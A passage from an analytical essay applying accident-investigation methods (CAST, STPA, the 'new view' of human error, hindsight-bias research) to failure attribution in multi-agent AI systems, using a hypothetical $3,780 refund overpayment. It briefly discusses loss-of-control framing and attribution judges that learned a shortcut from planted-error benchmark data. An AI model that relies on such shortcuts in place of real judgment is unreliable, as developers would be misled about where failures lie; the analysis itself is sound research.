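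The method is Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides into five parts. According to joelparkerhenderson's *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, an online outline of the handbook, the analyst begins by defining the system, the loss and the hazardous state that led to the loss, working out the constraints that would have prevented that state, and writing down the events without blaming anyone.

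For the refund, the system might include the four agents, the reviewer and the managers who write instructions, issue credentials, keep the policy files and set workloads. The loss is $3,780. The hazard is that the company can send out more than it owes, and the constraint is that it must not. A further constraint might be that someone must detect an overpayment in time to recover it. The analyst records events neutrally, writing that the policy agent quoted $5,000 rather than that it failed to notice an outdated limit. This leaves open whether the agent could have noticed.

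Rasmussen's point about where an analysis stops also applies to CAST, because the analyst still has to choose the system's boundary. Another analyst might include the company that supplies the language model. With CAST, however, the analyst makes this choice openly, before anyone has found a culprit.

The next step is to draw the control structure. At the bottom, money moves from the company's account to customers. The payment agent controls this directly, and the reviewer can halt a transfer. The checking agent decides which requests reach the payment agent, using an amount from the intake agent and a limit from the policy agent. Managers are above all of them, and directors and auditors are above the managers. Little feedback probably travels upwards. A customer who gets too little will complain, but one who gets ten times too much may not. Unless someone compares payments with orders,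 managers could keep believing that refunds were working well.

The third part covers the controllers one at a time, starting at the bottom. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on CAST list each controller's safety responsibilities, unsafe control actions, context, and process model flaws as the things to record. The table leaves out the responsibilities to save space.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Process model | Context |
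|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | Sent $4,200 | The request had passed its check | Credentials with no cap |
| Reviewer | Did not halt the transfer | Perhaps that the agents had already checked the amount | 300 approvals a day |
| Checking agent | Passed the request | The limit was $5,000 | Instructions to compare the amount only with the limit |
| Policy agent | Quoted $5,000 | The file was current | Nobody had retired the file |
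| Intake agent | Requested $4,200 | Unknown: it may have misread the amount or miscopied it | No later agent compared the amount with the order |
| Managers | Did not retire the file, set a cap or reduce the workload | Perhaps that the $500 limit was in force | Nobody had the job of retiring old files |

The analyst then looks for weaknesses in the structure as a whole. MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) has an older list of the steps, with one for communication and coordination and another for changes over time. Both matter here. Someone cut the refund limit from $5,000 to $500 and presumably thought the change had taken effect, but it never reached the file that the agents used. Each controller could also have assumed that another was comparing the amount with the order.

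Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) distinguishes the events of a loss, the conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic factors that allowed those conditions. In the refund case, the event is the transfer, and the conditions include the wrong figure and the missing cap. The systemic factors are poor management of change and too much reliance on the next safeguard. Leveson argues that work on the systemic factors improves safety the most, because they contribute to many different losses. For example, a company that still uses an old refund limit may well be using old tax rates too.

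Finally, the analyst recommends changes to the control structure and a way to check whether they work. The company could check every request against the order, put one person in charge of policy files, and set the payment cap separately so that one outdated file cannot disable two safeguards. Each week, it could also compare refunds paid with refunds owed. Leveson says recommendations often need to supply missing feedback, as this comparison would.

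An analyst who had only the trace could not complete most of this. Leveson ran into the same difficulty with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. She worked from the Dutch Safety Board's finished report and could not get much of the information she needed, so she wrote down the questions that investigators using CAST would have asked. For the refund they might include:

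- Did the person who cut the limit know that the agents read it from a separate file?
- Did someone decide that the payment agent needed no cap, or was that the default?
- Why did the checking agent's instructions leave out the order? Perhaps the agent had no access to order records.
- Could the reviewer see the amount owed next to the amount about to go out?
- Had the company overpaid before, and who would have noticed?
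- Who settled on 300 approvals a day, and had any reviewer objected?

The answers are in people's memories, configuration histories, emails and accounts.

Some evidence suggests that this extra work turns up causes that other investigations miss. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which invited more than 60 of its staff. In one workshop, groups of two to five people applied CAST to two real events and compared their findings with the official reports. Participants noted that the reports lacked most of the CAST findings, including mistaken engineering assumptions and the reasons for unsafe human behaviour.

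The trial's conditions favoured CAST, though, because an expert was on hand to answer questions and no control group spent the same time on the same events with a conventional method. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily better. About a third of the participants missed some sessions, and Thomas and colleagues say that reading about CAST is no substitute for supervised practice. It would be hard to give every failed agent run this much attention.

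### Applications to AI

Most work on AI in this tradition uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which applies the same model before an accident to find out how a system could become unsafe. An exception is *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The slides describe a project that investigates AI incidents, analyses the associated losses and applies system theory to make AI safer.

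AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean anything from a powerful system breaking out of a laboratory to a society slowly becoming dependent on AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) define it as a system going outside the safety constraints that controls were meant to keep it within. Using STPA, they go through the parts of a simple control loop (the controller's decision rule, its process model, the process under control, the actuators and sensors, and the delays between them) and ask at each point how AI could make things go wrong. They then try out these questions on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats.

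They observe that every AI in a system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a loss. However, they studied only the simple loop, and they say they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. The refund system has several agents and a human reviewer, so their framework does not yet cover it. They also leave open whether the framework could apply to AI far more capable than today's.

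Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment describe a component. A responsible developer needs these scores, but they cannot show that a deployed system is safe, because safety also depends on procurement, staffing, incentives and many other things outside the model. The paper's title refers to AUC, a common score for how well a model separates two classes, and to Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which challenged the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. Kroll and colleagues think many current safety techniques end up passing responsibility to front-line developers and consumers.

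The argument matters for attribution because a company could use an attribution tool to improve each agent's score without looking at the payment cap. Kroll and colleagues support their case mainly with past disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and with examples of AI systems that caused harm. These cases are good evidence that organisational failings can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that such failings underlie most failures of AI agents, some of which may really be mistakes by a model.

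### Objections

One objection is that these methods suit systems whose behaviour people have specified, whereas a language model learns its behaviour. Leveson (2026) says that software does not "fail" unless the hardware does, and that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended. That is hard to reconcile with the intake agent's error. Nobody intended the agent to write $4,200, and the same model might copy the figure correctly the next 99 times. The error looks more like the random component failures that older safety methods were designed to handle.

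Barrett and colleagues apply the objection to older hazard analysis instead. Those methods, they say, work best when components behave predictably, do not learn and follow explicit objectives, and AI violates many of those conditions. An analyst using STPA asks what a controller must not do and what would stop it, and doesn't need a specification of how the controller makes decisions. Leveson's method has always included human controllers, whose behaviour nobody specifies either. This reply seems good enough for the refund, since checking the amount against the order would catch the extra zero whatever had happened inside the model.

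The reply is weaker when the safeguard is a language model. In STAMP, risk depends on how well controls enforce the constraints, not on the probability of failures. But a checking agent that catches most overpayments enforces its constraint only most of the time, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often it misses and how much is at stake. A company can measure the error rate only by testing. It can use STPA to identify which errors to test for, and Leveson's advice to write down a design's assumptions and watch for changes in them would help when a supplier updates the model.

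Another objection is that a thorough analysis can be mistaken for a safe system. Leveson raises this danger herself, citing a Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official inquiry concluded that the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for features that might make it unsafe. Kroll and colleagues give the same warning about "symbolic compliance", where organisations carry out risk management activities for their own sake.

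Language models may make this worse, because they can produce safety documents quickly. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, warn that a model drafting an STPA may cite a standard that does not exist, or write a constraint that nobody could test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool makes the model consider all four kinds of unsafe control action for every action of every controller, and it generated between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. It also blocks the finished report until automatic checks find no errors, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding them. These are sensible precautions against gaps and vague wording, but they cannot establish that the controllers in the analysis match the ones in the company.

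Leveson recommends starting the analysis before the design is fixed, when the findings can still change it, and strengthening internal controls over later changes. This gives the analysis a practical purpose, but its value still depends on the facts that go into it. If an analyst modelled the refund system from the company's written procedures, the diagram would show the current policy's $500 limit. The analyst would discover the $5,000 limit only by looking at the file that the policy agent reads.

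## The "new view" of human error

CAST starts with the controls around an action, but another group of safety researchers starts by asking why the action seemed reasonable at the time to the person who took it. The group's best-known members are Sidney Dekker, David Woods, Richard Cook and Erik Hollnagel, who between them have studied pilots, doctors and nuclear plant operators. They call their approach the new view of human error, although Dekker (2017) says it was already 50 years in the making.

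### Error as a starting point

Dekker contrasts two views of human error. In the old view, human error causes accidents, so an investigator looks for people's wrong decisions and bad judgments and stops after finding them. In the new view, an error is a symptom of deeper trouble, so an investigator who finds one must still work out how it relates to people's tools, tasks and workplace.

Renaming a human error does not explain it. Dekker's examples of labels for human error include "loss of situation awareness" and "procedural violation", but also "managerial deficiencies". If an investigator looks past the reviewer and attributes the refund loss to a manager who set a bad workload, the investigator has only moved the error to someone more senior, whose choice also needs explaining. Perhaps the company had frozen hiring, or the queue had grown for months without anyone deciding that it should.

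This view assumes what Dekker calls the local rationality principle, that people do what makes sense to them given what they know, what they are paying attention to and what they are trying to achieve. The refund reviewer has little time to review a payment that an agent has already checked, in a queue where almost every earlier payment was correct. Approving it is sensible and usually correct.

Cook, a physician, writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that people in such jobs both produce what the organisation sells and defend it against accidents. Outsiders stress production while things go well and defence after something goes wrong. Cook calls each of their actions a gamble. A gamble that ends in an accident looks foolish afterwards, but few people notice that the successes were gambles too. Organisations are often vague, sometimes on purpose, about how much risk they will accept for the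 sake of speed, and the people at the sharp end settle the matter by acting. The refund company may never have decided how many overpayments it would tolerate to get refunds out on time, and in effect the reviewer decides that 300 times a day.

### Necessary and jointly sufficient

Like Reason's Swiss cheese model, Cook's case against root causes starts with layers of defence. A small fault rarely gets past all of them alone, so an accident needs several faults to combine. Each is necessary but not sufficient, so none is the root cause. Cook thinks people look for one anyway because they have a social and cultural need to blame something specific.

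*Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a post on the engineer John Allspaw's blog Kitchen Soap, brought this argument to people who run websites. Its title comes from a sentence by Hollnagel, Woods, Dekker and Cook, who add that the conditions behind accidents usually come from "the pursuit of success". Allspaw concludes that looking for the root cause of a failure is like looking for the root cause of a success.

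Blumen's *How, Not Why* gives a software example. Part of Amazon's cloud service went down, and a headline blamed an engineer who had "fat-fingered" a command. The engineer did type the wrong command, but Amazon's script was supposed to reject invalid commands, and a bug in it let this one through. The refund loss also involved a wrong entry and a check that didn't work.

Cook's view is more compatible with attribution research than it may seem. If the contributors to an accident are "each necessary," each one passes the but-for test, so Cook's argument allows that correcting the intake agent's $4,200 would have prevented the loss. Zhang and colleagues can defend picking the earliest mistake as a convention without disputing what Cook says about the number of contributors.

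The argument also assumes that the system has defences. If a team of agents answers a question and nobody checks the answer, one mistake might be enough to cause a failure. "Necessary" is also too strong for contributing factors such as the reviewer's workload.

Cook also argues that repairs aimed at the last act before an accident do little good, because the same combination of faults is unlikely to recur and each new safeguard makes the system more complicated. A fifth agent that looked for extra zeros would be one more component whose instructions could go out of date. This warning is useful, but Cook states it as a general principle and offers no data for it. The refund company would still be safer with a payment cap, even though a cap is also a new safeguard.

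### Fischhoff's experiment

Cook calls hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents. The classic evidence is a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

Students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read it with an added final sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of these groups the sentence was false. All the groups had the same evidence about the war, so any difference between their estimates had to come from the last sentence.

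Students who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings had the same effect. Students gave a Gurka victory 21.3% without an ending and 38.4% when they read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all of them, students thought an outcome was more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

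The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11.

Fischhoff next asked new students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. He asked others to guess what those uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so trying to set the outcome aside barely helped.

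Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's original hindsight-bias result have had mixed outcomes. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists three attempts. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. Hundreds of other papers report hindsight bias in settings from labour disputes to medical diagnosis, so the general effect seems secure, though the size of Fischhoff's original result may not be.

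Fischhoff accepted that learning an outcome can justify a change of mind. Someone who had seen several very similar wars could reasonably raise their estimate of the odds of a Gurka victory after hearing of another one. A developer who finds the same kind of step in 30 failed runs, and seldom in successful ones, also has good reason to suspect that step. A single failure justifies a much smaller change of mind. Fischhoff also thought that hindsight hinders learning, because people who believe they could have predicted a surprise see little reason to revise their ideas.

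A commentary printed with the 2003 article quotes Woods and colleagues as saying that accident reviewers who know the outcome tend to overlook the uncertainties, competing demands and dilemmas that people faced, so the right choice seems obvious.

### "Should have"

Hindsight usually produces sentences with "should have" in them, such as "the policy agent should have noticed that the limit was out of date". Dekker objects that such a sentence describes a world that did not exist, in which somebody noticed, and does not explain why nobody noticed in the real one.

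Some attribution software has to produce sentences of this kind. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model has to name the steps that led to the failure, give reasons, and describe the "ideal action" at each step. Another model scores the answers from 1 to 10, partly on whether the proposed actions are reasonable. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also hypothetically replaces the real action with an ideal one, without rerunning the system.

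Other researchers, including Huo and colleagues in their survey, ask when a failure became inevitable. In Fischhoff's first experiment, none of the participants who read a story without its ending thought any outcome was inevitable, while 2.1% of those who were told an ending gave it a probability of 100%. This small difference suggests that people more readily see an outcome as inevitable once they have been told it happened.

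Attribution researchers have a good defense of one kind of "should have". Their but-for test also relies on a world that did not exist, but a developer can check the result by rerunning the system. Treating that result as an explanation is a problem, because it doesn't show why the agent wrote $4,200.

A rerun also cannot show whether an action was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues count a step as a decisive error only if someone first judges the action to be wrong, and hindsight can influence that judgment. The policy agent quoted a $5,000 limit from a file that gave no sign that it had lapsed, and a careful human clerk reading the same file would have quoted the same limit. The agent's answer looks like a blunder to someone who knows the money has gone.

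### What you look for is what you find

In 2009, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel published a study of accident investigation manuals. Every manual they examined used what they called a complex linear model, in which several causes may combine but still lead step by step to the accident. The manuals generally included instructions to consider people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and his co-authors concluded, much as Leveson had, that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions they start with: "what you look for is what you find". Those causes then determine what gets repaired.

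Their evidence came from the manuals, so it shows what investigators were told to look for. That investigators then find little else is a reasonable inference. Lundberg and others followed it up by interviewing 22 investigators, in a study that Patient Safety Learning's *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) summarises. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", where a remedy was already available, much as Rasmussen's stop-rule predicts.

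The principle applies to every method, including those that safety scientists prefer. An article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, says that the models behind accident analysis, such as dominoes, Swiss cheese and STAMP, are rarely visible. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that even major accidents have not always disproved a safety theory, because people afterwards explain the accident in a way that fits the theory. The new view is open to the same criticism. Every action has some context, so an investigator who believes that error is always a symptom will always find a deeper problem behind it.

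Attribution software narrows the search much further than any of those manuals. The output format for the judge in *Who Broke the System?*, for example, allows only an agent and a step. A busy developer will plausibly take that answer for the whole explanation, though this is an inference.

A tool's training examples also narrow its search. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro, the benchmark with planted errors. As a side effect of the planting, the agent recorded its reasoning at each step up to the error and then, in 310 of 311 runs, stopped. Models trained on these runs located the error at least 99.7% of the time, against 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which had no such training. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, because they had learned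 to look for the place where the reasoning stopped. GPT-4.1 lost only about four points, so the problem came from training on those labels and does not discredit every judge.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that the original Who&When benchmark consists entirely of failures. Testing a tool only on failures doesn't show whether it would also flag the same action in a run that succeeded. Cook's remark about gambles is a reason to check this. If the policy agent quoted the $5,000 limit in 2,000 refunds and only one went wrong, the quote by itself explains little about the failure.

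*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes OAT, a method that learns the pattern of successful runs and flags departures from it. Hollnagel would probably like the idea of studying ordinary work, but a departure from the usual pattern is not necessarily an error. For example, an agent that stopped to query the $4,200 would also have been doing something unusual.

### Outcome knowledge in language-model judges

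The hindsight argument against attribution tools applies a finding about people to software. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well have picked up hindsight bias, but that needs testing.

There are some general tests for hindsight bias in language models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) has a model assess independent evaluators' estimate of a quantity. In one version the model also receives the true value, which the evaluators did not know. A shift in its assessment towards the true value counts as hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites another study in which language models comparing clinical timelines shifted their judgments once they had the outcome, much as people do.

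Jhang's own experiment is closer to Fischhoff's. A model reads an everyday situation and estimates how likely an outcome is. In other versions, it is told that the outcome happened and asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. Comparing the versions separates the effect of knowing the outcome from the effect of the instruction. Jhang warns that the situations come from a public dataset, which the models may have seen in training, so a shift in the estimates does not prove hindsight bias. The experiment mainly tested whether asking a model for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce this and other biases, and it found no reliable reduction.

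*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related weakness in judges of chat assistants, "fallacy oversight", in which they may ignore faulty reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct. This bias can hide errors in a successful run. It is a separate question whether knowing about a bad result also makes models see errors that are not there.

At least one attribution tool, *CoLFA* (2026), tries to limit hindsight bias. It gives its judge the outcome but tells it to assess each action by the agent's task and the information available at that step. Dekker would ask a human investigator to do the same. Fischhoff's students could hardly follow a similar instruction, though a model might do better or worse.

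A stronger precaution is to withhold the ending. In AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, a judge sees the run one turn at a time and raises an alarm when it thinks a failure has occurred. On 55 failures that had not been planted, GPT-4.1 identified the right turn 54.5% of the time. It could not have relied on how the run ended, so these traces contain some evidence of failure that can be found without hindsight.

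To measure hindsight bias directly, researchers would need to show one judge the same step with different endings. In the refund case, the judge would assess the policy agent's $5,000 quote from a trace that stopped at the quote, from the full trace, and from an altered trace in which the customer received the correct $420. If it called the quote a mistake only when the company lost money, it would be judging the outcome. The test would be easy to run, because a model can judge each version without remembering the others. No attribution study appears to have published such a test, so the claim that these tools show hindsight bias remains an inference.

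### From people to agents

Investigators using Dekker's method reconstruct the situation a person was in. This should be easier for an AI agent than for a pilot, because a company can store the agent's context as text, including its instructions, the messages and files it received, and the results of its tool calls. Nobody can recover everything a pilot saw and remembered.

The method works well on three of the four refund agents. The policy, checking and payment agents each did what a file, an instruction or an approved request led them to do, and people can change all of these.

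Reconstructing the situation does not work on the intake agent, which wrote $4,200 even though its context contained the customer's message asking for $420. A more careful reconstruction may never reveal a reason for the error.

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, object more generally that words such as "decision", "attention" and "intent" carry assumptions from psychology, including that behaviour expresses an inner state. An observer can reasonably infer doubt when a person hesitates, but an agent's apparent hesitation comes from a statistical process, so it is not reliable evidence of doubt. They take no position on whether agents have inner lives, because their argument concerns what an observer can infer.

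The objection is most damaging to interviews, which the new view relies on. An investigator would ask the human reviewer what the screen showed and what seemed urgent. The intake agent could answer similar questions fluently, but its answer would come from the same kind of process that produced the error. Lasser-Chere and her co-authors call such an answer a "post-hoc mirage". They want regulators to rely on records that the surrounding system captures at the time instead of on an agent's account of itself. They acknowledge that human explanations are also unreliable, but they think a person's account is at least anchored in a continuing self with a stake in the story.

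Their paper is a conceptual analysis with no experiments. It leaves much of Dekker's method intact, since a person's knowledge corresponds roughly to an agent's context, and a person's goals correspond to its instructions. Human attention has no such counterpart. A language model weights some parts of its input more than others, but nothing guarantees that the safety-critical part gets priority. "It made sense to the agent" is therefore best read as meaning that the output was likely given the input.

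Developers can test that claim by running the intake agent 1,000 times on the original message. If it writes the wrong amount twice, the error is a rare slip, and the system needs a check that will catch it. If it does so 200 times, something in the input or the instructions is producing the error, and developers can change one line at a time to find out what. Investigators cannot test people this way, because a surgeon cannot repeat the same operation 1,000 times with no memory of the earlier ones. The test requires the same version of the model and the full inputs, which many logs lack.

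The reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is something between a record and a self-explanation. It is part of the record made at the time, and it helps to locate errors. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game runs, the accuracy of three untrained judges fell by 42 to 46 points. But those errors were planted, and knowing where an error appears in the reasoning does not show that the reasoning caused it.

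### Does the new view excuse bad conduct?

Critics complain that if every action made sense to the person who took it, nobody ever behaves badly. A commenter on the Kitchen Soap post made a similar argument about Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. The speed sensors froze, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots held the nose up when they needed to bring it down. The commenter called holding the nose up the root cause, because pilots with enough altitude can recover from a stall by diving. Allspaw answered that the pilots climbed for a reason, and that preventing similar accidents depends on finding it.

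Allspaw then quoted from a safety review for Air France by a panel that, he says, included Hollnagel and Woods, two leading advocates of the new view. Pilots and others repeatedly told the panel that line managers had no power to hold pilots accountable for improper actions. Captains may depart from procedures when safety requires it, but the panel found that a small percentage "abuse this general guidance and routinely ignore some rules". The review criticised the airline for tolerating this misconduct.

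This answers only the cruder version of the complaint. Allspaw treats the findings as further contributing causes, which makes the captains' behaviour a feature of the organisation. Cook says that hindsight heavily biases any judgment that an action was an "error" or a "violation". Some of those judgments are still correct, and neither writer gives a rule for recognising them.

Investigators can use the local rationality principle to explain the captains' actions without excusing them. A captain who skips a checklist because it is tedious is doing something that makes sense to him, but it is still wrong. Whether an action was acceptable depends on what the person knew and was obliged to do. Investigators can reduce the effect of hindsight by asking the person's colleagues, if they do not know the outcome, whether they would have done the same.

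An agent has no conduct to excuse, so in the refund case the complaint applies to the people around it. Whoever issued the payment agent's credentials without a cap may have been following a standard template, or may have ignored a written rule because setting a cap took longer. Either explanation makes the choice understandable, and the loss is $3,780 in both cases, but only the second involves a breach of duty. A just culture, an arrangement for protecting people who make honest errors, is supposed to treat these cases differently.

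## Do multi-agent failures have a single cause?

People who say that complex failures have many causes can mean three different things. They may mean that a failure has several necessary conditions, so that removing any one of them would have prevented it. They may mean that competent analysts can read the same trace and reasonably name different steps as the cause. Or they may mean that some failures have no decisive step.

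Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others, and the claims differ in how much they undermine automated attribution. Researchers can accept that failures have several necessary conditions without changing their tools. If analysts reasonably disagree about what caused a failure, the labels researchers use to score the tools become doubtful. If some failures have no decisive step, a tool that always names one will sometimes be wrong.

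### Several necessary conditions

All five conditions in the table pass the but-for test, so each was necessary for the refund loss. To work out how much each one contributed, an analyst might use the Shapley value, a common tool for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. The analyst adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the change in the result from adding it. A condition's share is its average credit over all the orders.

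Five conditions can occur in 120 orders. The company loses the money only once all five are in place, so the last condition in each order is credited with the whole loss. Each condition comes last in 24 of the 120 orders, so its share is one fifth, or $756 of the $3,780.

These equal shares add nothing to the fact that all five conditions were necessary. A reader can't tell from them that an engineer could set a payment cap in an afternoon while hiring more reviewers might take months, or whose duty it was to do either. The shares also depend on which conditions the analyst lists. If the customer's request for the money counts as a sixth condition, every share falls to one sixth, although nothing about the loss has changed.

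The shares also depend on estimates that an analyst cannot get from the trace. The example assumes that a lighter workload would have prevented the loss, but a real reviewer with 100 approvals a day might still have missed the transfer 40% of the time. The heavy workload would then raise the chance of a loss from 40% to 100%, but only when it is added last, which happens in one fifth of the orderings. Its share would be one fifth of 60%, or 12%, and the other four conditions would get 22% each. An analyst who guessed 80% instead of 40% would give the workload 4% and the others 24% each.

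Investigators can still look for a decisive error when a failure had several necessary conditions. Those conditions only contradict the stronger assumption that one early mistake was enough to cause the failure by itself.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, looked for combinations of conditions behind 22 failures over eight weeks in a real system. The system was a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and used models from eight providers. Every failure was silent, meaning that the automated checks reported no problem during the failure, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Under Wu's protocol, the investigator has to explain why each failure happened when it did and not before, by finding the set of individually harmless conditions that had occurred together for the first time.

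One of these failures began with a malformed character in text the assistant had collected from the web. The character cut short a request, which the server then rejected. A logging function wrote the error message into the same output that the next program read as data. A language model assigned to find patterns in that data wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest.

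Wu divides the causes of such failures into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the problem, and a concealer that keeps people from noticing it. In this case the malformed character was the trigger and the logging function an amplifier. The most important repair was a single operator that redirected the error messages. One change was enough, as the but-for test would predict, but it didn't address the earliest fault. Wu argues that fixing triggers achieves little, because another malformed character will always turn up, and reports that every failure that recurred did so after a repair that addressed only the trigger.

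The study supports the claim about necessary conditions, but its design made that result very likely. The study included a failure only if something went wrong and the checks missed it, so each one had at least two contributors from the start. Investigators then had to find a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer, so Lundberg's principle that you find what you look for applies here too. Wu also studied only one system and classified the failures with an AI assistant, which helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. No independent analyst checked the classifications. The study is better evidence that such combinations occur than that most agent failures involve them.

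### Analysts who name different steps

Two analysts could agree on every but-for result and still disagree about which step to blame, because a step must also be a mistake to count as the decisive error. In the refund case, nearly everyone would call the intake agent's $4,200 a mistake. One analyst might also fault the policy agent for quoting a limit from a file without checking the file's date. Another might excuse the policy agent and fault the checking agent, reasoning that any checker should look at the order.

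*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that this kind of disagreement is normal, and that benchmarks with one correct answer per failure hide it. The paper introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 logs of the same two kinds of system that Who&When covers. Its three annotators had between five and more than ten years' experience in AI and were hired after interviews and a trial task. Each annotator reviewed every log alone, marked the faulty steps, and wrote down what was wrong with each and what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

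Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and the remaining 56.1% by one. To show how reasonable people can disagree, the paper describes a task that agents could start either by searching the web or by writing code. An analyst who expects a web search will call the first code a mistake, while one who accepts either approach will look for the error later.

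The researchers then ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model had named them, and compared this ranking with the annotators', rather than checking one answer against one label as before. They scored the match with nDCG, a measure from search engine evaluation that runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the steps that most annotators marked are at the top of the list.

The models did well on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the long Magentic-One runs, against 0.24 for a random ranking, and 0.80 on the short runs, against 0.42. The paper contrasts these scores with the nearly random step accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported on Who&When, and concludes that the earlier results came from assuming a single right answer, not from weakness in the models.

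That conclusion is too strong, partly because the two scores measure different things. Suppose all three annotators mark step 2 of the refund and one also marks step 4, and a tool ranks step 4 first and step 2 second. A benchmark with one right answer would give the tool zero because its first choice is wrong. nDCG gives three points for step 2 and one for step 4, and divides the points for second place by 1.58. The tool gets 2.89 points out of a possible 3.63, a score of 0.80. A model could therefore be just as bad at picking the most important step and still score much higher on nDCG.

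Scores on the old benchmark have also risen without any change to its labels. *DCFA* reports that GPT-5, reading each Who&When log in one go, found the labelled step in 15.9% of short runs and 3.4% of long ones. With DCFA, which first makes the model map how the steps depend on one another, it found the step in 47.6% and 24.1%. A better method could hardly have tripled the score if the labels had been arbitrary, so the low scores of 2025 were at least partly due to weak methods.

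The disagreement among the annotators needs the same caution. They had to mark every incorrect action, including repeated mistakes of the same type, but did not have to say which one decided the outcome. Three analysts could therefore produce very different lists and still agree on the step that mattered most. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, who had to choose a single step, agreed well above chance, which is much stronger agreement than "56.1%" suggests.

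The way the percentages are calculated also makes the disagreement look larger. They are shares of marked steps, so a step that only one annotator marked counts as much as a step that all three marked. If individual marks are counted instead, about 65% were on steps that at least one other annotator also marked.

Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise. An annotator spent about 31 minutes on each Magentic-One run, which averaged 33 steps, so people will have missed things. Repeated runs of one model also disagree with each other, which the paper treats as further evidence that failures have several valid explanations. But the researchers had set the models to answer with some randomness, so the runs would have varied anyway. Pooling more runs or several different models raised the scores, which would happen if each model had a distinct and reasonable perspective, but also if the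 models were making random errors that averaged out.

Researchers could separate reasonable disagreement from noise by having annotators mark the same logs again some weeks later, since people who disagree with their own earlier marks don't have a settled view. They could also show annotators each other's written reasons and ask whether they accept those reasons. Until someone does this, MP-Bench supports only the limited claim that experts often disagree about which actions were mistakes, sometimes because they have different but defensible ideas of how the task should have gone.

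### Failures that no single correction would prevent

Analysts can disagree about the cause of a failure even when there is one to find. But a small change to the refund example produces a failure that no single correction would fix, however carefully anyone reads the trace.

Suppose the company adds a second intake agent as a safeguard. Both agents read the customer's message without seeing each other's work, and both request $4,200. The payment agent has instructions to pay the higher amount if the two differ, so that no customer is underpaid. The rest of the system is unchanged, and the company again loses $3,780.

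Now apply the test for a decisive error to each intake agent, at steps 2 and 3:

Correct agent A only: the payment is the higher of $420 and $4,200, which is $4,200, so Δ(A, 2) = 0

Correct agent B only: the payment is the higher of $4,200 and $420, which is $4,200, so Δ(B, 3) = 0

Neither error is decisive, because the other would cause the loss on its own. If the policy, checking and payment agents followed their instructions correctly, the set of decisive errors, C, is empty. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined. A common example is two people who each throw a stone hard enough to break the same window.

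The result depends on what happens after a correction. If every later action becomes correct, as Zhang and colleagues' wording implies, correcting agent A's request also corrects agent B's, and C contains agent A. But the definition then works only if we assume that agent B's mistake disappears. In a real rerun, agent B would read the same message again and might well repeat its mistake.

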